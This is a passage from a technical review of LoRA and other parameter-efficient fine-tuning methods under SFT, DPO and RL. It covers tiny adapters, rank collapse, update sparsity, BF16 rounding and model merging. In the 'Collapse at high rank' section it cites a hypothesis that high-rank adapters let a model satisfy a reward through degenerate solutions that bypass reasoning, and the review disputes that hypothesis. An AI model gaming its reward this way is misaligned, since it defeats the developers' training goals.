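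LoRA can do worse than full fine-tuning even when the adapter has enough parameters. In SFT on 10,000 OpenThoughts3 examples, larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank didn't help. Thinking Machines Lab think the cause is that a product of two matrices is harder to optimise than a single matrix. Both methods reached their lowest loss with small batches, so the problem may be easy to avoid.

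### From rank 1 to 13 parameters

If 320,000 bits is the most a run can supply, about 160,000 parameters should be enough to store them. LoRA can't test this on an 8-billion-parameter model, because its smallest setting already has 3 million. LoRA-XS can. It freezes the $r$ largest pieces of the singular value decomposition of $W$ and trains only an $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$, which recombines them. The change to the weights is

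$$\Delta W = U\Sigma R V^{\top}$$

where $U$ and $V$ hold the singular vectors and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values. At rank 16, LoRA-XS trains 256 numbers per matrix, whatever the size of the matrix. At rank 1 it trains a single number, which strengthens or weakens the largest piece of $W$.

Even one number per matrix adds up. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 80 layers with seven matrices each, so LoRA-XS has at least 560 parameters. To go lower, Morris and colleagues introduced TinyLoRA, which builds $R$ out of fixed random matrices $P_i$:

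$$W' = W + U\Sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i P_i\right)V^{\top}$$

Only the $k$ coefficients $c_i$ are trainable, and many matrices can share the same coefficients. If $k = 1$ and every matrix shares the coefficient, the whole model has one trainable number. Changing that number changes billions of weights, but only along one fixed line through the space of possible weights. Training a small number of parameters can therefore still change many weights.

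Morris and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K with both objectives. They tried seven learning rates at each size, used the best, and averaged over three random seeds. They report that the model's accuracy before this training was 76%.

| Trained parameters | GRPO (%) | SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Thirteen parameters take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy as RL, and it worked best with at least a million parameters.

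The comparison changes both the objective and the source of the data. SFT learned from solutions in the dataset, while GRPO learned from the model's own responses. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that SFT on the model's own outputs might behave differently, and the information argument supports this. If a model generates responses, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the SFT loss, the selection reveals at most 1 bit about the reward for each response generated, just as in RL. Repeated passes over the same text could still fill a small adapter with irrelevant detail. So part of RL's advantage in this experiment may come from training on the model's own responses.

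Larger models reached 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning with fewer trained parameters, both in absolute number and relative to model size. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with a trillion parameters might be trainable for many tasks by adjusting only a handful of parameters. This is a long extrapolation, since their largest model had about 8 billion parameters.

### What tiny adapters teach

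The 76% baseline is uncertain, because elsewhere in the paper Morris and colleagues list the 7B model at 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning and the 3B model at 76.0%. They list the 7B model at 91.8% after training 13 parameters and 91.7% after full fine-tuning. Measured from 88.2%, the gain from training 13 parameters is 3.6 points instead of 15.

Morris and colleagues' results on harder problems have a similar weakness. They report average scores across six benchmarks of 40.3% for the untrained 7B model, 50.1% with 13 trained parameters, 53.2% with 196 and 55.2% with full fine-tuning. By these figures, training 196 parameters gives 87% of the full gain. But the scores for the untrained model and full fine-tuning come from an earlier study that trained base models, while Morris and colleagues trained instruction-tuned ones.

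Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) tested the untrained base version of Qwen 2.5 7B. Their scores on several of these benchmarks, including 88.0% on GSM8K and 64.0% on Math500, were almost the same as those Morris and colleagues list (64.6% for Math500). The 40.3% may therefore belong to a different starting model, in which case some of the apparent gain came from instruction tuning and not from the adapter. In Kulkarni and colleagues' tests on instruction-tuned Qwen models, adapters with up to four parameters produced no gain distinguishable from noise.

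Tiny adapters had a clear effect on the base model. Kulkarni and colleagues measured each model's sampled accuracy, where tokens are drawn at random from the model's probabilities, as in GRPO training. They also measured greedy accuracy, where the model always takes the most probable next token. The table shows GRPO's gains in points over the untrained model.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | Math500, sampled | Math500, greedy |
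|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Untrained accuracy (%)* | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | +6.9 | −1.3 | +6.9 | +0.8 |
| 64 | +15.8 | +1.0 | +14.4 | +4.0 |

Most of the gain disappears with greedy decoding. The adapters seem mainly to have made random samples more like the answers that were already most probable under the model. Setting the sampling temperature to zero changes only one number, yet it raises GSM8K accuracy from 64.9% to 88.0% without training, so it isn't surprising that training a few numbers can have a similar effect. Morris and colleagues suggest a related theory, that the model already has the knowledge it needs and training changes only its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

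The number of trained parameters needed also depends heavily on the model family. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models for the same accuracy. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters and needed about 500 to reach 85% on GSM8K. In a test on 3-billion-parameter models with 100 trained parameters, Llama scored 60% and Qwen 74%. They note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. If so, RL would mostly be bringing out solutions the model had already learned, and the 13-parameter result would be weak evidence of how many parameters a model needs to learn something new.

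Kulkarni and colleagues found the same divide. With up to four parameters, TinyLoRA raised accuracy by at most 1.9 points for the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. These models also got very little information from their rewards. They solved only 1 to 3% of the training problems, compared with 42% for Qwen. As a result, all four responses earned the same reward in at least 90% of their groups, and GRPO learned nothing from those groups. A reward supplies about 0.19 bits on average at a 3% solve rate, compared with 0.98 at 42%. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the adapters were too small for these models or the problems were too hard.

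### Replacing the policy gradient with a search

With only a few numbers to choose, a developer doesn't need gradients. In October 2026, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced GRPO with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best setting of a few variables when each test is expensive. Their version, LlMBO, works as follows:

1. It loads a candidate adapter, which is just a few numbers, and counts how many of 256 training problems the model solves.
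2. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. This predicts the score of any untried setting and how uncertain the prediction is.
3. It uses the predictions to pick the next candidate from a region around the best setting so far, then repeats.

Averaged over the base models from four families, LlMBO beat GRPO on sampled GSM8K accuracy by 0.6, 1.4 and 0.9 points when training one, two and four parameters. It used about 30% of GRPO's training computation and no more memory than generating text. LlMBO can also train directly for greedy accuracy, which GRPO can't do because GRPO needs random samples.

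LlMBO's score of between 0 and 256 contains at most about 8 bits, whereas GRPO can get up to 256 bits from the same number of responses. Training four parameters evidently takes so little information that LlMBO can discard most of what is available and still do as well. Its advantage faded at eight parameters, and with 256 parameters it scored 4.7 points below GRPO on Math500, averaged over two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models. The extra information a policy gradient can use may be unnecessary for four parameters, but it matters as the adapter grows.

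### Conflicting results at rank 1

Yin and colleagues concluded, contrary to Thinking Machines Lab, that very small adapters can't learn complex reasoning. They compared full fine-tuning with more than a dozen parameter-efficient methods under RL with checkable answers. Their main model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had already learned long reasoning through SFT. They trained it on about 17,400 mathematics problems for 1,024 steps. The LoRA variants used rank 32 unless the table gives another rank.

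| Method | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| DoRA | 46.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9 |
| LoRA+ | 43.9 |
| LoRA | 42.5 |
| Normalisation only | 41.8 |
| VeRA | 40.7 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| Untrained model | 40.5 |
| IA³ | 22.3 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 |

Every method used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. If that rate suited full fine-tuning, then by the tenfold rule it was far too low for LoRA. Yin and colleagues tested other rates for LoRA, but only lower ones. Adam moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so in 1,024 steps no entry of $A$ or $B$ could move by much more than 0.01. LoRA+, which raises the learning rate for $B$, did better than LoRA, as one would expect if the shared rate was too low.

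The 7-billion-parameter results also point to undertraining. That model trained for 8,192 steps, eight times as many, though with a quarter of the batch size. LoRA scored 54.8% and DoRA 55.0%, so the gap between them shrank from 4 points to 0.2.

The shared learning rate explains the differences between ranks less well. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512, so a low rate should hurt these ranks about equally. Yin and colleagues reported scores of 40.5% at rank 1, 42.3% at rank 8, 43.9% at rank 16 and 42.5% at rank 32. The 1.4-point drop from rank 16 to rank 32 suggests that differences of more than a point can be noise, so the 1.8-point gain from rank 1 to rank 8 is weak evidence of a minimum number of trainable parameters.

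The averages also don't match the plain means of the six benchmark scores listed beside them. Those means are 36.6% for both the untrained model and rank-32 LoRA, 34.5% for rank-1 LoRA, 38.8% for full fine-tuning and 40.6% for DoRA. On this measure, rank-32 LoRA didn't improve the model and full fine-tuning gained only 2.2 points. An experiment in which full fine-tuning improves the model so little is weak evidence of how many trainable parameters the improvement needs.

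Having too few trainable parameters can keep a model from improving, but it can't explain the lowest scores, because the adapter could always have stayed at its starting values. PiSSA, MiLoRA and IA³ all scored far below the untrained model, so their training must have gone wrong. The next section discusses why PiSSA in particular fails under RL.

### Collapse at high rank

If RL needs little capacity, extra capacity ought to be harmless. *Structure Over Scale*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a case where it wasn't. *Structure Over Scale* tested LoRA on the base version of Qwen3 8B, using GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath:

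| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 79.3 | 79.3 | 78.1 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 73.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

The low-rank results in the table are consistent with the information argument. The run made one pass through the problems, with eight responses to each, so it supplied at most about 43,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has 2.7 million parameters, and no higher rank did better.

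The collapse at high rank needs a different explanation. A rank-256 adapter can represent every change that a rank-1 adapter can, so the good solutions were still available, but training failed to reach them. Full fine-tuning didn't collapse, even though it trained far more parameters than any of the adapters. The ICML abstract suggests that a high-rank adapter lets the model satisfy a simple reward through degenerate solutions that bypass reasoning. That is hard to reconcile with the results, since most of the reward was for correct answers and the collapsed models gave almost none.

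The full paper, from November 2026, more cautiously describes a limit on stable training that depends on rank, batch size and the learning-rate schedule together. Training at rank 64 worked with a batch size of 64 but collapsed with batch sizes of 128 and 256, in both random seeds tested. Larger batches also meant fewer updates, because the number of passes through the data stayed the same. Raising the number of responses per problem from 8 to 16 didn't fix training at rank 256.

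Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse with the same base model and the full DeepMath dataset, using a constant learning rate tuned for each rank. In *Structure Over Scale*, a constant learning rate made every method collapse at once at the main batch size, so all the reported runs lowered the rate gradually. This suggests the paper's set-up was close to unstable from the start, and that high-rank LoRA was the first to fail.

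DoRA avoided the collapse at every rank tested, though the highest was 64. QuanTA, which builds a high-rank change to each matrix from a chain of small trained arrays, also avoided it. The best QuanTA run scored 84.0% with at most 35 million trained parameters, while LoRA at rank 64 scored 73.1% with 174 million. Even under the same objective, then, how an adapter's parameters are arranged can matter more than how many there are.

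None of this helped the study's two other base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, whose best LoRA and QuanTA runs all scored below 4%. *Structure Over Scale* proposes that the best kind of adapter depends on how much text the base model was trained on, which was about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and 15 trillion for the other two. A simpler possibility is that these two models rarely solved such hard problems and so had almost no rewards to learn from.

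### Denser rewards

The argument can be tested more directly within RL, where the amount of information per response can vary. In *RL Learning with LoRA*, a practitioner's account of adding LoRA to an RL library, kalomaze considers the density of the learning signal the main limit on LoRA. If that is right, a reward on every token should require a higher rank than a single reward at the end of the response.

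Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project from 2026, tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the MATH problems. The algorithm was always GRPO, but the rewards came in three densities:

- The outcome reward was one mark for a correct final answer.
- The process reward was a score for each step of the reasoning, from a model trained to judge steps.
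- The distillation reward scored every token by how much more probable a larger Qwen3 model found it than the student did.

Gernitis tested five ranks and full fine-tuning with each reward, using three random seeds, for 54 runs in all. The untrained model scored 37.5%. The process column gives peak accuracy because accuracy in every process-reward run later collapsed to around zero.

| | Outcome (%) | Process, peak (%) | Distillation (%) |
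|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 55.0 | 46.7 | 42.7 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 45.0 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 54.7 | 51.0 | 43.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3 | 48.3 | 42.0 |

A rank-1 adapter did about as well as full fine-tuning with all three rewards. Gernitis concludes that this falsifies the capacity argument, and that optimisation dynamics determine how large an adapter must be for RL.

The runs were too short to support that conclusion. Each had 100 steps of 16 responses of at most 1,536 tokens, so the distillation runs covered fewer than 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about a million parameters and could store about 2 million bits. Even at 1 bit per token, the densest reward would barely have filled the smallest adapter, and the typical response was probably well below the maximum length for much of the run. The results would therefore also be flat under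 the information argument. With only 100 test problems, the accuracy figures are also uncertain by about 5 points, almost as much as the whole gain from distillation.

The collapse under process rewards also happened with full fine-tuning, so rank wasn't the cause. The model earned credit for each reasoning step, so it learned to write more steps until it ran out of space before giving an answer. The distillation reward was denser but training stayed stable, so density alone wasn't the cause either.

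### Where DPO falls

A preference label carries at most 1 bit. But the DPO gradient also contains the texts of both responses, and these may come from outside the policy. Let $F$ now stand for everything the data could teach, including people's preferences and the habits of whoever wrote the responses. The same steps as before give

$$I(g;F) \;\le\; I(\text{texts};F) + I(\text{label};F \mid \text{texts}) \;\le\; I(\text{texts};F) + 1$$

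In online DPO, the current policy writes both responses, so the texts contain no new information about $F$, and each pair provides at most 1 bit, from its label. Online DPO should then need about as few parameters as GRPO with checkable answers. In offline DPO, other models or people often wrote the responses, and the policy can learn from the texts how those models or people write. In a dataset as large as the one for the Apertus 1.5 offline run, the labels contain at most 246,000 bits, which would fit easily in a rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B. If each pair had 1,000 tokens in total, the texts could contain up to 246 million bits, about forty times as many as the adapter could store.

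The policy probably doesn't have to learn most of that. SFT rewards higher probability for every token in the example, whereas DPO only needs a gap between the two responses, and their shared features largely cancel out. If the chosen responses are consistently longer, or all come from one model with a distinctive style, a single change in the policy could separate chosen from rejected responses in most pairs. A tiny adapter might then reach a low DPO loss without improving the model. Adding an SFT term on the chosen response, as many developers do, would bring back the need to fit individual tokens.

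There is little evidence to test these predictions. Oi and colleagues' rank comparison fits them, since only the version of DPO with denser feedback clearly improved at higher ranks, but they tested only one model. Sidahmed and colleagues tested ranks as low as 1 with human preferences, but they used RL with a reward model. Feng and Yang compared LoRA with full fine-tuning for DPO on GPT-2, but they did not look for the smallest adapter that works.

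No published study seems to have used DPO with LoRA-XS or TinyLoRA, or with only hundreds of trained parameters. The most informative experiment would train the same tiny adapters separately on pairs of the policy's own responses and on pairs from other models. If the information argument is right, training on the policy's own pairs should require fewer parameters, even though the loss is identical.

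## What does each choice do to the weights?

In full fine-tuning, DPO and RL leave most of the stored weights unchanged or nearly unchanged, while SFT changes almost all of them. Much of this difference comes from small learning rates and the rounding of stored numbers, and probably little of it from the DPO loss itself. LoRA changes almost every entry of each adapted matrix, but only along a few directions. Models with either pattern of changes can behave alike, because many different changes to the weights have the same effect on a model's responses.

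### Update sparsity

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public checkpoints from before and after a stage of training. They define update sparsity as the share of weights that stay the same:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta_1 - \theta_0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

Here there are $n$ weights, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. Two values count as equal if they differ by no more than $10^{-5}$.

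By this measure, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. The SFT stages in the same study left only 6 to 15% unchanged. KTO, SimPO and ORPO models resembled the DPO ones, and so did DeepSeek-R1-Zero, at 86.0%. The changed weights were in every layer and every type of matrix, but the normalisation layers hardly changed.

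The changes were also nearly full rank, averaging 99.8% of the maximum for the 8-billion-parameter DPO model. A change can be both sparse and full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix affects 0.02% of its entries, but the change has rank 4,096. A rank-16 LoRA update to the same matrix usually changes all 16.8 million entries.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run from the same starting point, freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with 40.3% for the first. The two models agreed on 94.0% of their weights at the usual tolerance, and on all of them at a tolerance of $10^{-4}$.

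The frozen weights match automatically, which inflates the agreement. If the first run left about 81% of the weights unchanged, as in the released model, then only two-thirds of the remaining weights matched. The looser tolerance is also very generous, because the learning rate peaked at $5\times10^{-7}$ and Adam would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move a weight by $10^{-4}$. The experiment shows that freezing most of the weights did no harm. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, since developers would first need a full run to find which weights to freeze. Reusing the selection from another run would miss many weights. When two runs differed only in random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

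The sparsity figures depend on the tolerance, some of them heavily:

| Model and objective | Unchanged at $10^{-5}$ (%) | Unchanged at $10^{-8}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO after SFT | 91.4 | 62.6 |
| Mistral 7B, PPO on mathematics | 80.8 | 52.5 |

A fixed tolerance doesn't suit weights of different sizes. If a weight doubles from $10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-6}$, the test counts it as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a tolerance proportional to the weight, which counts two stored values as equal only when they are identical. By this measure, 36 to 92% of the weights were unchanged in the RL models it tested, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% in the SFT models.

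Some checkpoints have been measured with both tests. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77.4% of the weights in DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, were unchanged under the fixed tolerance. The proportional test gives 53.8%. The better test still shows a contrast between SFT and RL, but RL leaves a smaller share of weights unchanged than the first reports suggested.

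### How much of the sparsity comes from rounding?

Most released models store their weights in BF16, which has 128 values between one power of two and the next. The number 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-6}$, so the spacing there is

$$\frac{2^{-7}}{128} = 2^{-14} \approx 0.00006$$

As with a quantised base, an update changes the stored value only if it exceeds half the spacing. Half the spacing is about 0.00003 here, so a single Adam step at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ is about 60 times too small to change the value.

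The effect on training depends on the software. If it keeps the weights only in BF16, it rounds each step away, and the weight may never move. Most software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where small steps add up, and the BF16 value changes after about 61 steps in the same direction. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, which O'Neill and colleagues found best for full fine-tuning with SFT, a single step is almost enough. Two runs could therefore move every weight in the 32-bit copy, while one changes few BF16 values and the other changes most of them.

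Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tested this explanation with GRPO on five models of up to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the BF16 values stayed the same. The median weight was between 0.010 and 0.018 in size, far too large for a step of $3\times10^{-6}$ to change its BF16 value. These figures describe single steps, so they aren't directly comparable with the 81.4% for a whole DPO run, but they do count against Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that training leaves about 70% of the weights untouched throughout.

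When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that it mostly disappeared when the weights were in 32-bit precision.

*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) has the most relevant test for preference optimisation, because it includes DPO. Altaf fully fine-tuned two models with fewer than a billion parameters, keeping the weights in 32-bit precision. At most about 0.001% of the weights were unchanged after each run, including the DPO runs on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In an earlier set of runs that stored the weights in BF16, 77 to 98% of them never changed.

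Rounding also affects which learning rate works best. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, trained only the last $k$ layers of a model and looked for the best learning rate. With a 32-bit copy of the weights, the best rate was roughly proportional to $1/k$. With BF16 alone it was proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$, so going from one layer to sixteen divided it by 4 instead of 16. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the rate in BF16 shrinks each update and also makes more of the updates vanish, so a smaller reduction is enough. The pattern appeared under both SFT and DPO, which suggests that rounding has the same effect under both objectives.

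Mukherjee and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that a model needs to change little when the training responses resemble its own. They report that SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar responses left only about 7% unchanged. The same loss can therefore produce sparse or dense updates, which is good evidence that the loss alone doesn't determine sparsity. It is weaker evidence for their explanation, because they relied partly on public checkpoints whose learning rates and training lengths differed. A KL penalty made almost no difference in their GRPO runs, which left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

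The objective probably affects sparsity mostly through the learning rate. In Miahi and Belilovsky's experiments, GRPO became unstable at rates above about $5\times10^{-6}$. Developers also use low rates for DPO, and a low rate leaves most BF16 values unchanged.

### Is the change really full rank?

Altaf found that counting directions makes almost any update look full rank. The count treats a strong direction and a barely detectable one as equal. An alternative, the stable rank, gives more weight to the strong ones:

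$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

where the $s_i$ are the singular values of the update and $s_1$ is the largest. Suppose an update has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. Its ordinary rank is 100, but its stable rank is $(100 + 99)/100 = 1.99$.

Altaf calculated both measures for updates to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and for random matrices of the same shape. The count includes every singular value that is at least 1% of the largest. The last column gives the strongest direction's share of the sum of squared singular values.

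| Update | Count (% of maximum) | Stable rank (% of maximum) | Strongest direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 97.3 | 9.7 | 4.2 |
| DPO | 96.6 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| DPO, half the labels swapped | 96.7 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| Text with scrambled word order | 94.1 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Random matrix | 99.6 | 43.6 | 0.6 |

The DPO update is hard to tell from random noise by counting its directions, but by stable rank it is about eight times as concentrated. It has a few strong directions and many weak ones, so "nearly full rank" is correct but is little guide to how well a low-rank change could have the same effect. Rounding can also add weak directions. In the DPO stage of a released 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, only 13% of the directions were stronger than simulated rounding errors.

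The run with swapped labels tests whether the preferences shape the update. Altaf exchanged the chosen and rejected responses in a random half of the pairs, which left no consistent preference to learn. The model then ranked held-out pairs correctly 51% of the time, compared with 65% for ordinary DPO, yet the two updates had almost the same shape. They differed more in direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.084 between two ordinary DPO updates and 0.040 between an ordinary update and the swapped one. Altaf made this comparison on one small model, and the ordinary DPO runs learned the preferences only moderately well, so the preferences might affect the shape more clearly in a run that learned them better.

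### DPO as maximum-margin classification

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical reason why the DPO loss itself might produce sparse changes. They assume that the weights move so little that each pair's margin changes linearly with them. Pair $i$ then has a fixed vector

$$\Phi_i = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta_0}(y_l \mid x)\big)$$

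and its margin is the dot product $\Phi_i \cdot \Delta\theta$. The DPO loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-\Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta})$, which is ordinary logistic regression. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of these vectors:

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_i A_i\,\Phi_i$$

The coefficient $A_i$ is the pair's weight in the DPO gradient, summed over training. It stops growing once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, so it grows for longer on difficult pairs.

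If some change to the weights can rank every pair correctly, a known result about logistic regression applies. The direction of $\Delta\theta$ gradually approaches the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, and only the pairs with that smallest margin determine it. For example, if two pairs have $\Phi_1 = (1,0)$ and $\Phi_2 = (3,1)$, they have equal weight at first, so the model moves along $(4,1)$. Over time, the direction of $\Delta\theta$ approaches $(1,0)$, which gives margins of 1 and 3 per unit of length. The second pair has the larger margin, so removing it wouldn't change this direction.

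Sasaki and Sato also assume that each vector $\Phi_i$ has few non-zero entries, because when two responses begin with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel. In five models with up to 9 billion parameters, 91 to 95% of the entries in a representative DPO vector were near zero, compared with 4 to 20% for SFT. An absolute cutoff for "near zero" would exaggerate this contrast, because only the DPO vector includes the factor $\beta$.

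A few decisive pairs, each with a sparse vector, should add up to a sparse change. But the argument explains less of the sparsity in real models than it seems to:

- The theory bounds the number of changed weights by the number of decisive pairs times the number of non-zero entries in each vector. If 7.5% of the entries are non-zero, as in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fourteen pairs could change every weight.
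- The concentration on a few pairs takes time. In the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, the top 10% of pairs held 11 to 12% of the total weight after one pass through the data and 44 to 52% after three. Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO run made only one pass.
- The theory assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the steps for each weight separately, so a weight with small but steady gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

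Rounding and low learning rates are a simpler explanation for the unchanged weights than the theory is, though the theory may well describe which pairs matter late in a long DPO run.

### Merging separately trained models

If two training runs change different weights, a developer might be able to combine them by adding both changes to the starting model. Sasaki and Sato tested this only on GPT-2 models with at most 355 million parameters. They trained one model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Merging lowered the DPO models' scores by about 0.03 each, from 0.668 and 0.645, and the SFT models' scores by 0.10 to 0.11, from 0.631 and 0.625.

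They also estimated how much training on one task would affect the other, and reported 11 to 35 times less interference under DPO than under SFT. Some of this reduction may come from the units, because their measure multiplies a direction of length 1 by the average of the other task's $\Phi_i$, which again includes $\beta$ for DPO but not for SFT. At $\beta = 0.1$, that alone would account for a factor of ten. DPO still did better on another measure that doesn't depend on $\beta$. The 1% of weights with the largest entries for each task overlapped by 11 to 25% for DPO and 49 to 68% for SFT.

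Wu and colleagues found the opposite for RL with checkable rewards. They averaged the weights of two 7-billion-parameter mathematics models that separate teams had trained by RL from the same base. The merged model scored 63.0% on MATH, while the two models had averaged 76.3% before merging. Averaging two SFT models instead raised the score from an average of 58.5% to 71.9%. The RL updates were sparse and nearly at right angles to each other, which should have made them easy to combine. Wu and colleagues' own merging method, designed for RL models, recovered much of the loss and brought the merged RL model to 70.8%.

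A dot product near zero predicts little interference only while the model responds linearly to changes in its weights. In a deep network, each layer processes the output of the one before, so two updates that work alone can still disrupt each other. These results also need checking. The averaged RL model scored below the base model's 71.5%, even though each parent had improved on it. Wu and colleagues also report the same merged scores for two different pairs of 1.5-billion-parameter models on both benchmarks, which suggests an error. Neither study merged large DPO models, so a developer who wants to do so would need to test the merged model directly.

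### Avoiding the main singular directions

Zhu and colleagues argue that RL avoids the parts of the weight matrices that matter most to the pretrained model. They compared the singular value decompositions of matrices before and after training. After RL, the singular values were almost the same and the leading singular vectors had hardly rotated, whereas SFT changed both much more. A DPO model and a SimPO model, both trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct, were as stable as the RL models.

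Their explanation begins with the size of the steps. RL learns from the policy's own responses, and its clipping or KL penalty limits how far the policy can move in a step. Under some assumptions about the shape of the loss, this also limits the change $\Delta W$ to each matrix. A standard theorem then limits the rotation of the top $k$ singular directions:

$$\sin(\text{rotation}) \le \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert_2}{s_k - s_{k+1}}$$

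The numerator is the largest singular value of the update, and the denominator is the gap between two neighbouring singular values of $W$. If $W$ has singular values 3 and 1 and the update's largest singular value is 0.1, the leading direction can rotate by at most about 3 degrees.

This bound applies to any small update, including one from SFT at a low learning rate. It shows that small updates preserve the main directions, but not that RL avoids them. To support the claim that RL does, Zhu and colleagues examined individual weights. They reconstructed each matrix from its largest singular components and marked the largest entries of the result as "principal weights". RL changed these less often than expected by chance. However, principal weights also tend to be large, and large weights need larger updates to change after rounding. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the small weights from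 the principal group, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, as expected if rounding were responsible.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated the matrices in some layers in ways that left the model's outputs the same. In those layers, the overlap between the weights that two RL runs changed fell to the level expected by chance. They take this as proof that the geometry of the pretrained weights steers training. But rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are large, so rounding could produce the same result.

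A stronger test restricted which weights RL could train. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training only the principal half of the weights averaged 53.8% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.4% for the other half and 57.4% for all the weights. The gap between the halves was similar after a longer run. In this test too, the learning rate of $10^{-6}$ may have been too low to change large weights much in BF16.

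If RL needs to avoid the main singular directions, PiSSA is a poor choice for it, because PiSSA starts its adapter from those directions. Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA under RL on two small models, using several learning rates. PiSSA did no better than LoRA, and at the higher rates it often collapsed earlier. However, PiSSA also needed a much lower learning rate than LoRA in Lee and colleagues' SFT experiments, so a rate that suits LoRA could be too high for PiSSA under any objective.

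MiLoRA also fell far below the untrained model in Yin and colleagues' experiments, which is a problem for the geometric explanation. Under that explanation, MiLoRA should suit RL well because it starts from the smallest singular pieces. The starting values don't confine the adapter to those directions, though, so training could have moved it towards the main ones. Zhu and colleagues could still be right about where successful updates lie, but choosing an adapter's starting directions is evidently not enough to keep training there.

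### Intruder dimensions

LoRA can also add new main directions to the weight matrices. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found that matrices trained with LoRA, unlike fully fine-tuned ones, have high-ranking singular vectors that the pretrained matrices lack. They call these vectors intruder dimensions.

A small example shows how one can arise. Let $W$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 3, 1 and 0.5, so its singular vectors lie along the three axes. Add a rank-1 update of size 2 along the direction halfway between the second and third axes:

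$$W' = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The second-largest singular value of $W'$ is 2.78, and its singular vector is about $(0, 0.79, 0.62)$, which isn't close to any of the original three. In a matrix with thousands of dimensions, a new singular vector can be almost at right angles to every important original one.

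Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the singular values of the intruder dimensions after training. The models then predicted pretraining text significantly better and lost very little accuracy on the new task, so these dimensions had been causing some of the forgetting. The researchers also found that intruder dimensions build up when a developer fine-tunes a LoRA model on one task after another.

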